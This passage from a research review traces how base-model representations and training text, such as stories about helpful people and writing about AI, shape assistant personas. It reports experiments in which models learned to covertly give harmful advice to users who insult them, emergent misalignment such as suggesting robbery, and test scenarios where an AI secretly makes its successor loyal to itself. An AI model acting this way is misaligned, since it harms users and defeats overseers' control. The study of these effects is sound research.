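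They next used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The table shows the five roles closest to each end of that direction.

| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic |
| Qwen 3 32B | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
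| Llama 3.3 70B | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

(The paper prints the Gemma list twice, once for the post-trained model and once for the base model, so one of the labels is presumably wrong. The other Gemma list has much the same character, with reviewer and evaluator at one end and hermit and bard at the other.)

To locate the Assistant, the researchers asked the models the same 240 questions with neutral instructions or none. The average activation for these answers lay only 3% of the way in from the professional end. It was much nearer the middle on each of the next nine directions.

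Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activation and the average of the $n$ role vectors from answers fully in character:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar{h}_r.$$

At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the direction in the table was above 0.71 in all three models. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

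The axis is a difference from an average, so its meaning depends on which other roles are on the list. Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for how professional a speaker sounds and one for how machine-like. The Assistant is at (4, 3), a consultant and a tutor are at (4, 0), and a ghost and a bard are at (−4, 0). The four other roles average (0, 0), so the axis is (4, 3), and steering along it makes a speaker sound more professional. Without the ghost and the bard, the average is (4, 0) and the axis is (0, 3), which no longer includes professionalism. The Assistant's being closer to a consultant than to a leviathan therefore isn't very informative. A list of 275 ordinary occupations would be a better test of which helpful people it resembles.

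Comparing the Assistant with each role separately avoids part of this problem. "Generalist" was among the five most similar roles in all three models, and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" were each among the top five in two. Llama's top five also included "teacher", and Qwen's included "facilitator" and "moderator". Most of these roles involve organising information or discussion for others.

Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant made all three models give fewer harmful answers to prompts that cast them as villains. They mostly gave harmless advice on the same subject, such as how to organise a boycott instead of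 vandalising a business, and outright refusals rose only slightly in some models. However, the direction was found in models that had already had safety training, so this doesn't show that the habit came from human writing.

### Steering the base models

Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the axis existed before post-training. First, they ran the post-trained Gemma's in-character answers through the base version and repeated the analysis. The three main directions were very similar in the two versions, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. But the base model only processed these answers and did not generate them, so the result shows only that it represents the difference between a consultant's prose and a bard's in nearly the same way as the post-trained model. This is not very surprising, since the base model was trained to predict both kinds of prose.

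The second test is more informative because the base models wrote the text. The researchers computed the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Base models don't reliably answer questions about themselves, so the researchers gave them sentences to complete. Three openings were about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two were about character ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). For each opening and steering strength, they generated 400 completions of up to 512 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each completion in a few words, then assigned those about purpose to one of ten categories and those about character to up to three of ten trait categories.

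As the researchers steered further towards the Assistant, more completions described supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting. In both models, spiritual and religious purposes became much less common, and completions about character mentioned more traits like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Gemma also produced fewer speakers who were outgoing, energetic, anxious or stubborn, while Llama produced fewer who were creative or curious.

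Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters that the base model already represents, and that associations such as being an AI are added later. Anthropic's summary of the research gives teachers and consultants as examples of the human roles behind the Assistant.

The evidence about therapists is weaker than the evidence about professionals. The researchers repeated the steering with the first principal component, which they had calculated from the role vectors without the Assistant's own answers. In Gemma, professional purposes rose even more sharply, but purposes related to mental health became less common. In Llama 3.1, this component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others, and the results were ambiguous. The Gemma result may mean that being professional is a major way in which characters differ, while the therapist's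 warmth is specific to the Assistant. This is only a guess, because it rests on one clear result from one model.

### Roles and kinds of writing

It is tempting to conclude that professionals' writing taught models to be assistants. There are several gaps in that argument.

Researchers found the axis in post-trained assistants, so the experiment shows what a base model associates with that direction. It doesn't show that the base model already used the direction to represent one kind of person. The direction could partly represent calm, well-organised prose, for example. Adding it would then favour therapists and consultants over preachers simply because of how each group tends to write about its work.

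The openings also affect which people can appear. The following numbers are invented. Suppose forum answers outnumber life coaches' web pages by eight to one, and that "My job is to" appears on one coach's page in 50 but in only one forum answer in 2,000. The ratio of coaches to forum writers among the texts containing those words is then

$$\frac{1 \times 1/50}{8 \times 1/2000} = 5.$$

Coaches would dominate the completions even though forum answers were far more common in the training data. This bias can't by itself explain why therapists became more common with steering, since the researchers compared steered and unsteered completions of the same openings. But it means that people who help strangers without describing it as their job had little chance to appear. The opening "I would describe myself as" has a similar bias, because it is typical of dating profiles and job applications.

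The purpose categories have the same limitation. Nine of the ten are occupations or personal roles such as parent and friend, and the tenth is "other". A programmer who answers questions on Stack Exchange in the evenings would count as a technology worker if she mentioned her job. A completion about being a chatbot would go under "other".

Even a perfect measurement of the roles a base model represents wouldn't identify the genre it learned them from. A base model could learn about therapists from their websites, advice columns, novels, or patients' complaints on Reddit. It is less likely to have learned from therapy transcripts, since few are public.

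In a part of the same study that comes closer to testing genre, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations between the post-trained models and users played by other AI models. They then checked which of 15,000 user messages led to replies near the Assistant end of the axis. Replies stayed near that end when users asked technical questions or requested how-to advice, editing, or small, well-defined tasks. People make much the same requests on technical forums and write tutorials that meet them. Replies moved away from the Assistant end when users disclosed emotional problems, pressed the model to describe its own experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

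This is hard to reconcile with the therapists in the base-model experiment. If the Assistant resembles a therapist, conversations about people's feelings should be familiar to it. Perhaps the base models learned about therapists mainly from pages that describe therapy in professional terms, and very little from what therapists say in sessions. Post-training could also explain the pattern, if the example conversations included far more coding and editing than emotional support. The simulated conversations can't distinguish between these explanations.

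Web pages would make a better test than sentence openings. Researchers could run pages of known format through a base model and measure how far along the axis each page's average activation lies. To control for topic, they would compare pages on the same subject, such as a forum thread, a tutorial and a company help page about a leaking tap. A high score for the tutorial would show that the base model represents tutorials as similar to the Assistant. It wouldn't prove that tutorials taught the Assistant anything, but researchers would be measuring text directly instead of inferring from professions.

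### Traits in the first 0.22% of pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* finds its directions in base models, which avoids one weakness of the Assistant Axis experiment. It uses 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and studies four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to be rude, so the researchers wrote descriptions of a character called Alex instead. In one, he has no patience for social niceties, and in its opposite, he is warm, patient and attentive. The model then continued an unfinished sentence about him, such as one in which a person who has missed a basic point asks Alex to explain it again. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to select coherent continuations that showed the intended behaviour, then subtracted the model's average activation for one version of Alex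 from its average for the other.

Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent sentences. The evil direction was close to full strength at around the 0.22% mark, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. Steering with the real directions had 3 to 10 times as much effect as steering with the controls, which were random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels.

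A rare genre could still be the source, even this early in training. If OLMo-3's data had the same share of FAQs as Wettig and colleagues' web sample, the model would have seen about 52 million tokens of FAQs by this point.

The early directions still steered the finished model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. Post-training on example answers weakened steering towards rudeness but not towards the other three traits. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only after preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The researchers attribute the change in rudeness to the polite style of the example answers, which fits the evidence from prompting that courtesy is a separate habit. In a partial replication on a second open model, Apertus-8B, early directions again steered the finished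 version, but directions for evil had almost no effect unless they came from late in pretraining.

Helpfulness wasn't one of the four traits, but it appeared in the comparisons. The opposite of evil Alex is "a natural helper", and the opposite of sycophantic Alex values intellectual honesty. The evil direction therefore separates a villain from a helper, but the subtraction can't show how much of the direction represents each. Also, a person who means well doesn't necessarily answer questions clearly.

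A side experiment that tested only evil is the most relevant to genre. The researchers elicited the trait through descriptions of Alex, dialogue, and short stories. The three resulting directions had cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each could make the model more evil in all three kinds of text. The kind of evil also differed. The dialogue direction produced more harm justified by moral ideals and very little sadism, while the description direction produced more attacks on people who had challenged the character.

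If the same is true of helpfulness, a base model would have partly different directions for a helpful forum reply, a helpful tutorial and a helpful character in a novel. Researchers could then check which direction is closest to the Assistant Axis.

### The pages behind an advice feature

The studies above start with a trait or role the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from the model's activations, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers can then connect a feature to actual writing by looking up which texts activate it most strongly.

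In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one area becomes malicious in others. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o. They looked for features that became more active after such fine-tuning, then steered with them to see which ones caused the malicious answers.

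Feature 89, labelled "sarcastic advice", was one of the ten strongest. The web passages that activated it most included a yoga lesson telling readers to crash to the mat and push through unbearable pain, a guide for executives who want a hostile workplace, and an article that proposes solving global warming by ignoring it. All three parody helpful writing. They address the reader directly and give instructions, and the workplace guide has numbered steps.

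Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten features seem to represent properties shared across long stretches of a document, with no obvious connection to the words that activate them. A feature for a genre would look much like this. Steering with the sarcastic-advice feature also made the finished GPT-4o give harmful answers, so a feature learned in pretraining and tied to a recognisable kind of web writing can change how the Assistant behaves.

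The passages are limited evidence of the feature's origin. The researchers took them from an open collection of web text rather than the data used to train the autoencoder, and a text that strongly activates a feature may not have taught it to the model. The search also kept only features that caused misbehaviour, so it would have missed a feature for sincere advice.

Researchers could use the same procedure to start from clear, courteous answers and find the features that produce them. They would then need to examine pages that activate each feature weakly as well as strongly, and sort them by format. The strongest examples alone can be misleading. For example, the feature for sarcastic advice might also respond, more weakly, to ordinary how-to articles.

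## Training on stories about helpful people

Even if a base model represents consultants and therapists as similar to the Assistant, text about such people may not change how the Assistant behaves. Testing this requires changing the training text and checking whether the Assistant's behavior changes. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, does this with short stories whose characters are all human. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, a post-trained Chinese model, and also ran one of the experiments on a base model.

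### Bees, crows and a test kitchen

Most of the stories show one person helping another. The researchers had a language model write the dialogue, then used a second prompt to have a model add third-person narration around it. The stories average 500 to 1,000 words, depending on the set, and have hardly any plot. In most experiments, the researchers turned each story into a chat example in which a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with the whole text. The user's request never mentions the trait the researchers planted.

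Many of these traits are deliberately odd. In one set, the helper starts talking about crows as soon as the other person forbids something. In a printed example, Oona, who works in a test kitchen, asks her colleague Selcuk how to calculate the shelf life of refrigerated food. He answers sensibly until she tells him not to use a particular dataset. After that, every reply includes something about crows, such as their memory for human faces or their habit of dropping walnuts on roads for cars to crack, but his advice is otherwise normal.

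Assistants don't usually respond to a prohibition with facts about crows, so if the fine-tuned Assistant does this in a conversation about bathroom tiles, it almost certainly got the habit from the stories. If the helpful characters talk about crows and the rude ones talk about bees, the animal the Assistant mentions shows which kind of character it copied.

### Harmful advice after an insult

The first experiment used a more worrying trait, secretly sabotaging people who are insulting. The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories about everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. In most stories, both people are polite and the helper gives good advice. In the sabotage stories, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The three sets had 0, 100 (1.7%) and 2,000 sabotage stories.

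To test the fine-tuned models, the researchers had another model play a user in 12 new situations, including a child's fever and a circuit breaker that kept tripping. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations after an insult and in none when the user stayed polite. The rates after an insult were 0.3% for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.9% for the version trained only on harmless stories.

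The 100 stories had an effect, but it's less clear what the model learned from them. An assistant might take an insult as a rejection of its advice and back down, which would be giving in to the user rather than sabotage. The researchers saw this in some of Kimi's conversations, so they wrote a second test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions an eight-month-old son and asks about pad thai. The user then insults the assistant's writing and asks whether to stir mashed banana or honey, which can give infants botulism, into the boy's oatmeal.

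GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the unsafe option in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario. When trained on only 100 stories, it almost never did. Kimi trained on 100 stories recommended the unsafe option in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases. Training on many sabotage stories clearly taught both models to give harmful advice after an insult, but the evidence that 100 stories were enough is stronger for Kimi than for GPT-4.1. The insult in the second test may also have been harder for the models to recognise, because it calls the assistant a stupid robot, while the insults in the stories never refer to machines.

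### A dislike of spreadsheets

Because the dialogue and the narration came from separate prompts, the researchers could also plant a trait in the narration alone. They made sets of 4,000 stories in which a helper works on spreadsheets or comforts someone going through a hard time. The helper always gives competent advice, but in one set the narration suggests a dislike of spreadsheets, for instance when a helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke at the mention of them. Two other models checked the narration, and the researchers removed any story that stated a preference outright. The hints weren't always subtle, though, because the check's instructions allowed phrases such as "her heart sank".

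They then asked Kimi to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% after stories whose helpers seemed to dislike them. The helpers in the last set also seemed to like giving emotional support, so the drop to 16% reflects both attitudes. The preference spread to tasks that weren't in the stories. Kimi chose logic puzzles over requests such as picking a romance novel 61% of the time when the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets and 32% when they had seemed to dislike them.

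GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap after training on the same stories, choosing spreadsheets 67% of the time in the first case and 19% in the second. However, training on neutral stories also made it choose spreadsheets much less often, and the researchers didn't investigate why.

The GPT-4.1 result also helps rule out the possibility that Kimi-K2.6 might have picked up the preference from a hidden signal in the spreadsheet stories, whose narration was written by an earlier Kimi model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's liking for owls by training on number sequences written by the other model, but only when the two share a base model. GPT-4.1 presumably has a different base model from Kimi's, so it more likely learned the preference from what the stories describe.

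### The affinity effect

To find out which characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers trained Kimi on 8,000 stories at a time. Half had a helpful, polite character and half had a rival. When someone forbade something, one type of character talked about bees and the other about crows. They then repeated the training with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

When the rival was a dismissive person who avoided answering, the helpful character's marker appeared in about 50% of test conversations and the rival's in about 10%. The gap was smallest, about 30% versus 20%, when the rival was a polite person asking for help. The helpful character also had more influence than a sarcastic helper, a saboteur, and a peer who worked through the problem with the other person. The Assistant copies characters more often when they resemble it, which the researchers call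 the affinity effect.

Part of the explanation may be that dismissive characters say less, so the model gets less practice with their marker. In the two printed examples, Selcuk mentions crows in six replies, while the dismissive character mentions bees in only two. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model had learned both habits and linked each to a kind of person. When the researchers instructed the same fine-tuned model to be dismissive, it mostly produced the dismissive character's marker.

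Characters can also resemble the Assistant in ways other than being helpful. In another experiment, both characters gave useful answers, but one was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply with a sentence in French. As the researchers instructed the model to adopt more of these features, that character's marker became more common, and it was already the more common of the two markers when the model was told to adopt two of the three features. Numbered lists are part of formatting, so a genre's layout may also affect how much the Assistant takes from it.

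The researchers also trained models on pairs of unhelpful characters. The saboteur and the sarcastic helper generally had more influence than the dismissive character. The saboteur means harm but still gives an answer, so answering may matter more than good intentions. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers trained just one model for each set-up.

### The same stories in a base model

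All these models had been through post-training, so their developers had already shaped the Assistant before the training on stories began. The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the rival-pair stories as plain documents, without a chat format. They then prompted it to speak either as the polite AI assistant from Askell and colleagues' 2021 prompt or as Fred, an annoyed friend who would rather watch television than answer questions.

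The polite assistant favoured the helpful character's marker in all five pairings. Fred favoured the markers of the sarcastic and dismissive characters over the helpful character's, but he favoured the helpful character's marker over those of the peer and the person seeking help.

This is the study's most useful experiment on what human writing teaches, because the stories had no finished Assistant to modify. The base model had learned, for example, that helpful people talk about bees, so it talked about bees when a prompt called for a helpful speaker. This happened even though the prompt describes an AI and the stories contain only people. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters didn't influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans.

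This result is open to the usual doubt about newer base models, because DeepSeek-V3.1 may have learned from chatbot text to associate AI assistants with helpful people.

### Yale sweatshirts and Wichita State cups

The affinity effect can also show what kind of person the Assistant resembles, without looking at a model's activations as the Assistant Axis study did. The researchers tried this with universities. They generated stories with a placeholder in place of a university's name, usually on an item such as the helper's mug or sweatshirt. They filled in an elite name, such as Yale or MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State, only after the stories were written, because a model that knew the university while writing might also have changed other things about the character, such as how rich the person seemed.

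This time the helpers began mentioning otters or octopuses when the other person was confused. After training, GPT-4.1 produced the elite helpers' marker in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' marker in 21.7%. Across six combinations of animals and writing styles, the elite helpers' marker was always more common, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Kimi showed a large gap under two training settings but no clear gap under a third, which used a higher learning rate (bigger changes to the weights at each step).

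The researchers then replaced the animals with moral views. In these stories, one character argues either that protecting future generations should be a top priority or that people alive today should come first. The table shows how often the models favoured future generations, in answers to open questions and in choices between two fictional charities. In the "random" column, university and opinion were unrelated.

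| Model and test | Before training | Random | Elite characters favour the future | Elite characters favour the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, questions | 25.2% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1, charities | 16.3% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 44.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6, questions | 23.3% | 61.3% | 84.2% | 61.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6, charities | 13.1% | 63.4% | 81.8% | 68.5% |

In each row, the models favoured the future more when the characters from elite universities did. The stories differed only in the names of the universities, so the names must have caused this. But in three of the four rows, training on the random version had a bigger effect than switching the universities. Merely training on stories that argue both sides moved the models a long way towards the future-focused view.

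It is unclear why the Assistant would resemble someone from Yale, since nobody trains it to have a degree. The researchers suggest that its broad technical knowledge might make it similar by coincidence, or that representing the Assistant as such a person might have improved the model's performance during post-training. They also mention that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university. The models might instead be influenced more by views from prestigious places, although earlier research on planted facts found that a source's credibility made little difference. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of fame. Yale appears in far more text than Wichita State, and a model may learn more easily from a story that contains a familiar name.

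### Evidence about a character, or a matching pattern

The persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The researchers say their results complicate this picture, because a story about other people isn't direct evidence about the Assistant. Suppose a user's request $x$ is for a story, and the reply $y$ features a man who talks about bees. An assistant with a habit of talking about bees and one without it could write that story about equally well, so

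$$\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{has the habit})}{P(y \mid x, \text{lacks the habit})} \approx 1.$$

By Bayes' rule, training on the story should then hardly change how likely the Assistant is to have the habit.

A defender of the persona selection model could argue that an author who keeps adding bees when users never asked for them probably likes bees, which would raise the ratio above 1. But the same author wrote just as many stories about crows, so this explanation predicts that both animals would appear about equally often. It doesn't explain why one appeared five times as often as the other when the rival was dismissive.

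The researchers propose that the model matches patterns in its internal states. Let $L_T(\text{story})$ be the model's state when the trigger $T$, such as a prohibition, appears in a story, and let $B$ be the marker that follows. Training teaches the model that

$$L_T(\text{story}) \rightarrow B.$$

If a prohibition in an ordinary chat puts the model in a similar enough state, the model produces $B$ there too. The state depends on how the speaker behaved before the trigger, so a chat with a polite assistant is closer to a story with a polite helper than to one with a dismissive helper. This account fits the results, including the gradual change as the model took on more of the sarcastic character's features. But the researchers don't specify how to measure similarity, so it would be hard to use the account to predict which of two new characters would have more influence.

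The two accounts have a lot in common. Marks and colleagues also hold that a model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters, and they recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. The stories about humans are mainly evidence against the idea that a training example affects the Assistant only by showing what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues published their essay seven months before *Story Imprinting*, and there doesn't seem to be a published reply.

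### From 8,000 stories to pretraining

If pretraining works the same way, page counts alone can't show which writing shaped the Assistant. A patient expert's forum answer would have more influence than an equally long comment telling a beginner to go away, and it could be hard to make up the difference with more such comments. In the sabotage experiment, using 20 times as many sabotage stories only tripled GPT-4.1's rate of severely harmful advice, from 9.1% to 27.5%.

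The Assistant would also pick up traits unrelated to being helpful. For example, a forum regular might explain things well but turn curt when someone hasn't searched for the answer first. As in the sabotage stories, the person gives good help until a trigger changes their behaviour. A model could learn the curtness along with the explaining, as well as the person's tastes and politics.

The effect would probably be much weaker in pretraining. The 8,000 stories in each rival-pair experiment contain about 5.5 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the 6 trillion used to pretrain OLMo-3-7B. They are also far more consistent than real writing. In the stories with a trigger, every helpful character reacts to a prohibition with the same animal, while helpful people on the web react in many different ways. From such varied writing, a model would be most likely to learn the habits that most helpful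 writers share, such as explaining in steps.

Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers diluted the stories with ordinary chat data, but the transfer was substantially weaker when they mixed the base model's stories with text resembling pretraining data. The second test should count for more because it is closer to the real situation.

Timing also matters, and in these experiments the models trained on the stories last. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) give an example of how strongly late training can affect a model's output. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the name Elara and words for lighthouses and clockmakers. These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data but do occur in preference-training data, although stories of this kind are a small part of the stories used in post-training.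 So a little text late in training may outweigh much more text from earlier, and the stories about helpful people might have much less effect at the start of pretraining.

Hamilton and Mimno's finding also shows how alike model-written stories can be. *Story Imprinting* adds variety by drawing characters' names from lists of nearly 400 and using many topics. But the stories probably still share a style, which could make a planted trait easier to learn from them than from human fiction or, especially, forum threads.

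The chat format can't be the only cause of the affinity effect, because the base model showed the effect after training on plain documents. In most of the experiments, though, the helper's words were part of a reply that the Assistant gave, so the model might have learned the habit as its own.

The same method could compare genres directly. Researchers could take several thousand answers written by people and format half as forum replies and half as FAQ entries. Whenever a question mentioned a deadline, the forum replies would mention otters and the FAQ entries would mention octopuses. The researchers would train a base model on these pages, prompt it to act as an assistant, ask it questions with deadlines and count how often it mentioned each animal. They would then repeat the experiment with the animals swapped. The results would show whether habits from forums or from FAQs transfer more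 readily to the assistant. Like other fine-tuning experiments, this one wouldn't show which genre taught the model to be helpful in the first place.

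## Writing by and about AI systems as a rival source

Recent base models such as Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 may have learned some of their assistant-like behaviour from earlier chatbots' output. If so, forum answers and tutorials may have shaped today's assistants less than the older experiments suggest.

Writing by and about AI can get into pretraining data in several ways. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted its answers on web pages that crawlers collect. Developers also mix instruction data, often written by another model, into pretraining data. People write a great deal about AI in news, research papers and science fiction. This writing could teach a model how people expect an AI to behave, even if the model never saw a chat transcript.

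### What developers put in, and what the web contains

According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, the developers added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to improve instruction following, and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the other pretraining text. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, suspected that this could explain why Gemma's base model refuses dangerous requests, since the filtering removes text in which someone complies with them.

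Research models are trained on such data too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ended the pretraining of their models with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One billion of those tokens, or 2%, were multiple-choice questions with answers, which the team included to train the models on the format of the tests.

Tice and colleagues also provide a rough measure of how much people write about AI. Their blocklist, which covers general discussion of AI and hostile descriptions of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, flagged 9.30% of their web data, which came from DCLM. After filtering with DCLM-fasttext, from the same project, the five helpful formats in Wettig and colleagues' sample (tutorials, Q&A forums, customer support, documentation and FAQs) made up 10.5%. So a model trained on such data gets roughly as much text about AI as text in those formats.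 The two categories overlap, since a tutorial on neural networks belongs to both, and a blocklist can catch pages that mention AI only in passing.

The 9.30% isn't an estimate of how much text AI systems wrote, because the blocklist would miss a chatbot's recipe that never mentioned AI and would catch a journalist's article about chatbots.

### Refusals in a model from before ChatGPT

Of an assistant's habits, refusing dangerous requests seems the most likely to come from chatbots, because few human genres show it. Kissane and colleagues tested three base models for it: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Meta trained LLaMA 1 on web pages collected before November 2022, so that model can't have learned from ChatGPT.

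Kissane and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests. Their prompts labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant but didn't describe the assistant. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and also looked through the outputs by hand. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their post-trained versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

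LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its post-trained version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", claiming that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. One of the researchers later guessed that base models refuse so often because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. People write this when they really can't help, whether or not the request is dangerous.

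Ordinary forum replies and conversations can't be the whole explanation. If the three base models were given equal numbers of harmless requests and refused 3% on average, none can have refused more than 9%. LLaMA 1 therefore claimed incompetence much more often when the request was harmful. It had somehow learned to connect harmful requests with not helping, even if its excuse came from those sources.

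The researchers also found a refusal direction in the models' activations. Steering the base models with it raised refusals to over 88%. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism those models already had. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction didn't work. That could be because its training data contained no ChatGPT refusals, but Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which sometimes repeats the instruction.

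A commenter on the post tried the same thing with Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. With plain speaker labels, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. This was a quick test of a model that often wrote nonsense, but the result fits the idea that a base model uses the prompt to predict what sort of speaker comes next. Another commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

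Kissane and colleagues also mention that Hewitt and colleagues found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B and had to discourage it from refusing requests without reason. The model's training data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT is an unlikely source of the tendency. Refusal therefore depends less on post-training than the genres on the web would suggest. Post-training still made refusals much more common in these experiments, and in LLaMA's case it also changed "I can't" into an explanation of why the assistant wouldn't.

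### What a cutoff date can settle

If a model trained only on text from before November 2022 shows a habit, ChatGPT's output wasn't necessary for it. Askell and colleagues' 2021 models were trained only on such text, and they answered courteously when the prompt included 14 example dialogues. LLaMA 1 was also trained only on such text, and it showed a crude form of refusal.

Even with an early cutoff, the text may include writing by or about AI systems. OpenAI had already released InstructGPT, people had been writing dialogues with imaginary AI assistants for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and science fiction about talking computers is much older. A cutoff date also can't separate one genre of human writing from another, since forums, FAQs and tutorials were all online long before 2022.

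The most serious limitation is that older models can show what human writing is able to teach, but not how much it still contributes when chatbot transcripts are also available. Human writing may have been enough to teach a model in 2021 to act as an assistant, while a model from 2026 learns the same habits mostly from transcripts. Transcripts show an assistant's behaviour directly, so a model trained on many of them has less need to infer that behaviour from how a patient engineer answers questions on a forum.

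Comparing old and new models can't settle this either, because newer ones also differ in size, filtering and much else. A better experiment would be to train models of the same size on data that differs only in the text related to AI.

### Removing and adding writing about AI

Tice and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, comparing models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary data. For another, they replaced the pages flagged by the blocklist with other pages from the same collection. Two more were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and plot summaries.

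The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own. The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and recorded how often it chose the bad action. They had generated synthetic documents for about two-thirds of the situations and held out the rest to check whether any effect would carry over to those.

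| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions that had no documents. Documents about misbehaving AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over. The training data contained about 2,800 well-behaved documents for each matching question, so the fall to 9% is partly due to intensive training on the test's own subjects. The other questions also came from writing about AI safety, which makes them a fairly easy test of generalisation.

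The second row is the most relevant to human writing. A model trained on very little text about AI, when told that it was an AI assistant, still chose the good action 69% of the time on one set of questions and 78% on the other, compared with 50% for random picking. It probably learned this preference from writing about people, although the wording of the options may have made the choice easier, since some of the bad ones openly involve deceiving someone.

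The personality tests support this view less. When the researchers told the models to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire as an AI, the model trained on little AI text gave answers closer to random than the others did. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. But the synthetic documents hardly changed the models' five broad personality traits, including agreeableness. Writing about AI seems to have affected how the models handled deception and power much more than how considerate they were.

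### After post-training

The researchers then post-trained all the models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by the same 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data made bad choices 34% of the time on the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AIs.

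After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data. The claim that writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous therefore held weakly for the base models and not at all for these post-trained ones. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly.

Adding the documents about well-behaved AI late in training worked almost as well as including them throughout. In one version, the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, 500 million of them from these synthetic documents. That was less than 0.1% of all the text the model trained on. After post-training, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with the documents from the start. Even a small amount of instruction data might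 therefore affect the results of an experiment on human genres, especially if developers added it near the end.

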